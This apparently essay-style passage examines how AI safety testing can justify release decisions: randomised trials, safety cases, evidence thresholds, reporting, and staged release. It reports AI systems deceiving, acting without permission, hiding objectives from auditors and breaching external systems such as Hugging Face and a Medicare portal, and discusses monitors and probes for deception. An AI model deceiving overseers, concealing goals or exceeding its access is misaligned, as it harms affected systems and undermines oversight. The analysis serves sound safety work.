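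Duflo and colleagues' results also depended on what they measured. If they had looked only at whether factories met the legal limit, they would have found no clear benefit, even though average pollution had fallen.

### Objections to withholding tests

The trials described above show that a comparison group doesn't require leaving a product untested so that researchers can count the people it harms, which would be wrong. The Gujarat factories in the comparison group kept their usual audits, and California's agency chose at random which workplaces not to inspect. An AI trial could likewise give every product the current standard of testing and randomly assign only the extra work.

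Testers already leave much unexamined. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. If a team has time to examine five of ten products, choosing the five at random puts no more people at risk than choosing them by habit. Random selection could be more dangerous if the team already knows which products are riskiest, so it should test those first and choose at random from the rest.

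Patients can refuse to join a medical trial, but a chatbot's users, and the people they might harm, usually can't opt out of a trial that varies how much companies test. One reply is that companies already vary their testing without asking anyone, and learn less from it than they would from a trial. This seems persuasive for spam or rude answers, where one more failure does little damage. It is much weaker for help with biological weapons, because nobody could reasonably accept that risk on behalf of everyone else. Such categories should get all the available testing, even though a trial that excludes them can't show whether the testing works there.

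Researchers may also discover a serious fault during the trial. They should agree beforehand that the company will repair it everywhere at once, including in the comparison group. That makes the two groups more alike and the benefit harder to measure, so the trial may need to run longer.

Companies have their own reasons to refuse a trial. If a product hurt somebody, a record showing that it missed extra testing because of a lottery could be damaging in court. A regulator could reduce this worry by running the lottery itself and stating in advance that taking part is not evidence of negligence, though the statement might not bind a court. Companies may also fear that a trial will find no benefit from tests they have promoted for years. A regulator that makes those tests compulsory has more reason to find out whether they work, and it could require developers to supply the data.

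## From test results to a justified safety claim

Developers release AI models even though no published trial shows whether testing them reduces harm. For each release, they have to judge from incomplete evidence whether the model is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lays out the developer's judgment so that others can check it. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* describes such cases as already common in aviation and nuclear power.

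### What goes into a safety case

A safety case contains a claim, evidence, an argument that connects the two, and the assumptions the argument depends on. A company that reports only that "no harmful outputs were observed" supplies evidence but leaves readers to guess the rest.

The chemistry company might claim that offering version 4 of its chatbot on its website for six months won't create an unacceptable risk that somebody without chemical training makes a toxic gas. The claim doesn't cover trained chemists, later versions, or a chatbot that can order supplies. The table breaks the company's invented argument into steps.

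| Step in the argument | Support | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| A novice could make the gas only by following a full recipe | Chemists' opinion | Judged |
| The test conversations resemble what such a person would type | Comparison with requests that an earlier version blocked | Mostly judged |
| The chatbot almost never gives a recipe in those conversations | No recipe in 3,000 independent conversations | Measured |
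| Graders recognise a recipe when they see one | They caught 57 of 60 known recipes | Measured |
| The chatbot behaves the same way outside tests | It rarely mentions being tested | Both |
| Staff would close any leak within a day | They did so in nine of ten drills | Both |
| The remaining risk is worth taking | Benefits to users, weighed against possible deaths | Judged |

More testing would strengthen the two measured steps. But the case also fails if the chemists forgot an easier way to make the gas, and no number of clean conversations would reveal that.

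The company could make a simpler case if the chatbot couldn't write a recipe even with its safeguards removed. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses four kinds of argument, including that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe and that the controls on it are strong enough. When AISI began sketching safety cases, it thought capability tests were sufficient for some severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

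Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's safety mathematically. It suggests that a safety case should ideally end with an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

### How doubt accumulates

If an argument needs three independent premises and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

If a safety claim depends on seven independent premises and the company is 90% sure of each, the chance that all seven are true is about 48%. To be 90% sure of all seven, the company would have to be about 98.5% sure of each. This problem can arise even if the premises aren't independent. With three premises at 90%, the chance that all are true can be as low as 70%, and it reaches 90% only if the premises are always all true or all false.

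The 73% is the chance that the argument's premises hold, not the chance that the chatbot is safe. A chatbot can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong. But a doubtful argument can't support a very small risk estimate. Suppose the company calculates that the chance of a poisoning is one in a million if all the premises hold, but it would be one in 1,000 if any premise were false. The overall chance is then about one in 3,700, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that a premise is false.

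A second argument can help. If two independent arguments each have a 73% chance of being sound, there is a 93% chance that at least one is. The gain is smaller if they share a premise. For example, the chance falls to 87% if both assume that the company's list of gases is complete. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection that reduce dependence on any single safeguard. Measuring that reduction would require knowing how often the layers fail together.

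### How strong the evidence must be

Kaur derives a threshold for the evidence from the costs of the two possible mistakes. The cost ratio is the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model is worthwhile if the odds that it is dangerous, after the test, are no higher than 1 divided by the cost ratio. Since the likelihood ratio multiplies the prior odds, a clean result justifies release if

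likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (cost ratio × prior odds)

In Kaur's worked example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts with even odds that the model is dangerous. The threshold is therefore 1/(100 × 1), or 0.01. A result that just meets this threshold leaves about a 1% chance that the model is dangerous.

The number of clean prompts this takes depends on the failure rate that makes a model dangerous. If an acceptable model fails half as often as a dangerous one, the regulator needs 915 clean prompts for a dangerous rate of one in 100, 9,204 for one in 1,000, and 92,097 for one in 10,000. At a dangerous rate of one in 1,000, the chemistry company's 3,000 clean conversations would be far too few. They would give a likelihood ratio of about 0.22, which lowers a 50% chance that the model is dangerous to only 18%.

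People don't agree on the cost ratio or the prior odds, so the next table applies Kaur's formula to a range of values. The dangerous rate is again one in 1,000 and the acceptable rate one in 2,000.

| Cost ratio | 10% chance of danger before the test | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 211 prompts | 4,602 | 8,993 |
| 100 | 4,813 | 9,204 | 13,595 |
| 10,000 | 14,016 | 18,407 | 22,799 |

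At even odds, if two people's cost ratios differ by a factor of 100, one needs only twice as many prompts as the other. Disagreement about which failure rate is dangerous matters much more, because a rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many prompts. The last row also understates the number of prompts needed. Somebody who thinks a mistake would be 10,000 times as bad as a delay probably wouldn't tolerate a failure rate of one in 2,000, so the test would have to rule out much rarer failures.

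The more serious problem is that a company could choose the numbers to suit itself. If it says there is a 1% chance its model is dangerous and the cost ratio is 50, the threshold is about 2, and it needs no test. A company should therefore commit to both numbers before testing, and preferably let somebody else choose them. One candidate is the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form by early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But developers would then be setting their own standard.

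### What a report must state

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields for each kind of harm. For a reader to weigh a clean result, the most important are:

1. The procedure, including the version of the model, its settings and safeguards, and how testers chose their prompts.
2. The trial unit, which may be a prompt, a conversation or an entire red-teaming campaign.
3. The number of independent trials and the number of failures, both counted in that unit.
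4. The detection rate, measured on known faults, and the false alarm rate.
5. The coverage, meaning the harms, languages and kinds of attacker in the test, and the important ones left out.
6. The upper bound on the failure rate, with its confidence level.

With these, the chemistry company could replace "no harmful outputs were observed" with something like this:

> Testers held 3,000 independent conversations in English with version 4 of the chatbot, each up to five messages long, with its filters on. In each, they asked for help making one of 12 toxic gases, and the chatbot never gave a workable recipe. Graders caught 57 of 60 known recipes that another team had hidden among the answers. If real requests resemble these, we estimate with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 950 would produce a recipe. We did not test other languages, longer conversations or trained chemists.

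(The bound would be about one in 1,000 with perfect graders. The company has adjusted it for a 95% detection rate, which is itself an estimate.)

The new version is less reassuring, but readers can use it. If the website receives 100 such requests a day, the bound allows up to about 38 recipes a year. The company may decide that is too many and test more or add another safeguard.

Kaur says laboratories already hold all the data the template requires. That seems too optimistic about the detection rate, because few developers have tested their auditors on enough known faults to estimate it.

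Test results can mislead even when all the numbers are reported. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own audits of five benchmarks on two models and found that an audit's conclusion could be produced by software details that don't appear in the reported figures. None of their results passed all the checks they proposed for confirming a finding. This was a small case study, but it is a good reason to give outside reviewers the code and transcripts as well as the totals.

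### Have company reports improved?

In 2025, leading developers often published test results without explaining why they showed that a model was safe. OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat experts on several biology tests, but OpenAI didn't say what result would have convinced it that the model had this ability. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its "thresholds of concern" for biological weapons but mostly didn't make clear what those thresholds meant. Google DeepMind's model scored low enough on cybersecurity tests to make its safety conclusion plausible, but the company didn't state its threshold either.

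Some testers also made too little effort to bring out what the models could do. When other researchers repeated one of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind recalculated a score on AI research tasks to allow several attempts, and it rose from about 0.15 to 0.72. A company that relies on a low score therefore has to show that its testers tried hard enough.

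Kaur looked at nine public reports on leading models, the latest from May 2025, and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. Reporting has since improved. Outside testers' results for OpenAI's Astra include exact counts, such as 60 out-of-scope attacks in 499 runs. OpenAI has also published forecasts of misbehaviour and scored them after release, including those that were badly wrong. Comparing companies remains difficult because developers use different attackers, judges and numbers of attempts, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out.

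Tests have also begun to stop releases. None of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024 stopped one, but in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. OpenAI's head of safety systems told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an interview that thezvi quotes, that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. Sam Altman called the decision fairly normal, since the model wouldn't have been good for users, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to cancel it.

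Better reports don't guarantee that a company takes them seriously. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, later resigned because he thought AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he blames the companies' culture more than any missing rule.

### Claims that watching a model can't verify

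Laws increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape human control. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that red-teaming and similar tests can't provide it. If a model hides an objective whenever it is tested, its answers will look the same as those of a model without one. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is then 1, however many prompts the testers use.

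For each law or policy, Seth and Sankarapu compared the access to a model that its safety claims seem to require with the access that independent evaluators can usually get. They call the mismatch an "audit gap". None of their seven main examples, which include the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, gave evaluators enough access to check all its claims. These comparisons involve some judgment, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 laws and policies in their full list against the original text.

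They think behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as a limit on bias or proof that a model has a certain ability. Their argument is strongest for a model that hides its objective perfectly. In AuditBench, researchers trained models not to confess to planted behaviours, but an AI auditor using only ordinary chat still found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. If auditors found naturally occurring hidden objectives equally often and raised no false alarms, a clean audit would lower the estimated probability of a hidden objective from 10% to about 6.7%. That is some evidence, but far too little to verify that a model has no hidden objective.

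Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to examine models' internals as well. One method is a probe, a simple program designed to detect deception from a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. But the scenarios were constructed, so the result raises the same doubt as planted faults do. Under their proposal, evaluators would set the passing score beforehand, repeat the developer's analysis on secure computers, and publish the result, pass or fail. They admit that today's secure systems can't handle the full analysis for the largest models, and that internal evidence could prove as fragile as behavioural evidence. In that case, they say, governments should ask developers to prove less, which would at least stop companies from certifying things that nobody can check.

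### OpenAI's proposal for training

A model can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success at tasks.) OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

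The documentation covers three protections: training that doesn't reward cheating, barriers that contain the model, and live monitoring. OpenAI also wants developers to keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the objection that asking a team to argue that its own project is safe could encourage it to look only for favourable evidence. OpenAI's answer is a dissent report, in which a different employee looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run, according to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Training must also pause automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert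 in time.

These are sensible rules, but the automatic pause covers only alerts that nobody answers. It would not have stopped the test in June, when on-call staff at OpenAI saw an alert and decided to let the test continue. The dissenters and the leaders with vetoes also work for the company, so their independence depends on whether they can stop an expensive project without damaging their careers. OpenAI could test the process by planting a serious flaw in a few safety cases and counting how many the dissenters find.

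The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. In November, however, OpenAI described a wider process that requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

### Who has to prove what

People disagree about whether a company may release a model when safety tests are inconclusive. Some would allow it unless somebody shows that the model is dangerous, while others would first require the company to show that the model is safe. "Safe" can't mean free of all risk, since "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

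The choice of rule matters more when the tests are worse. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and a test that catches only 10% of the dangerous ones and raises no false alarms. If companies may release whatever passes, 90 dangerous models reach the public. Under a stricter rule, where passing this test doesn't count as showing safety, companies must hold back all 1,000, including 900 acceptable ones. The strict rule does less harm if releasing a dangerous model is more than ten times as harmful as delaying an acceptable one. With a test that catches 90%, only ten dangerous models get through, and the strict rule is better only if releasing a dangerous model is more than 90 times as harmful as delaying an acceptable one.

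The best argument for releasing AI models by default is that weak tests can't show that even a harmless model is safe. A strict release rule would therefore keep useful products from everyone, including tools that find security holes before criminals do. It would also favour large companies that can afford long safety cases, and it might achieve little if developers in other countries ignored it. Companies also learn about some failures only when people start using a model. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang goes further, calling the safety fears "made up", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. But the argument for releasing by default doesn't depend on his being right, because a particular product can be safe even if the wider danger is real.

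Supporters of the strict rule can also cite the weakness of the tests. If auditors usually miss serious faults, their failure to find one is a poor reason to expose millions of people to the model. It is reasonable to expect the developer to produce the evidence, because it has the money, the staff and complete access to the model, whereas outsiders may get only a few days. Drug companies already have to do this before they can sell a new medicine. Delaying a product is also reversible, unlike a mass poisoning.

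OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposed in late 2026 that companies should have to show adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set level of capability, but it left open how anyone would enforce this. OpenAI also wants to base the levels partly on a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders can't verify the figures it has published, and a developer that controls the measurement can influence when it has to show that its safeguards are adequate.

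The two rules can apply to separate uses of the same model. The chemistry company could release its chatbot by default for homework and cooking, where mistakes are easy to correct, and keep it from answering detailed questions about toxic gases until the company has made a safety case. This works only as well as the filter that separates these uses, so the strict rule must apply to the filter too.

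### Releasing in stages

A company can also collect evidence by releasing a model in stages, starting with a few people. Before each stage, it forecasts the failure rate, decides how it will count failures, and commits to a threshold at which it will stop the release.

For instance, the chemistry company might let a small group hold 100,000 conversations. It forecasts two dangerous answers and promises to stop if it finds six or more. If failures occur independently and the forecast is right, the company has only about a 2% chance of stopping needlessly. If the true rate is five times as high, it has a 93% chance of stopping, but that falls to 38% if its monitoring catches only half the dangerous answers. The company therefore has to measure its detection rate to choose a sensible stopping rule. It also has to commit to the number in advance, because managers will be tempted to explain away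 the sixth failure once customers are waiting.

Deploying a system in stages can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

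After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also adopted a stopping rule. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but an agent could still keep working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, which may be long enough to break into a system.

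Staged release doesn't work for harms that nobody notices. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover that its agent had got into Australia's Medicare portal. A two-week trial with the same monitoring would have ended with no incidents on record, and the company would have moved on to the next stage.

Staged release also doesn't work if the first failure is already a disaster. A rule to stop after one mass poisoning can only prevent later ones. Small stages are also unlikely to reveal such a failure in time, because it may be far too rare to appear in 100,000 conversations. And if the company publishes the model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies that people have downloaded. For these harms, the company has to make its safety case before the first stage.
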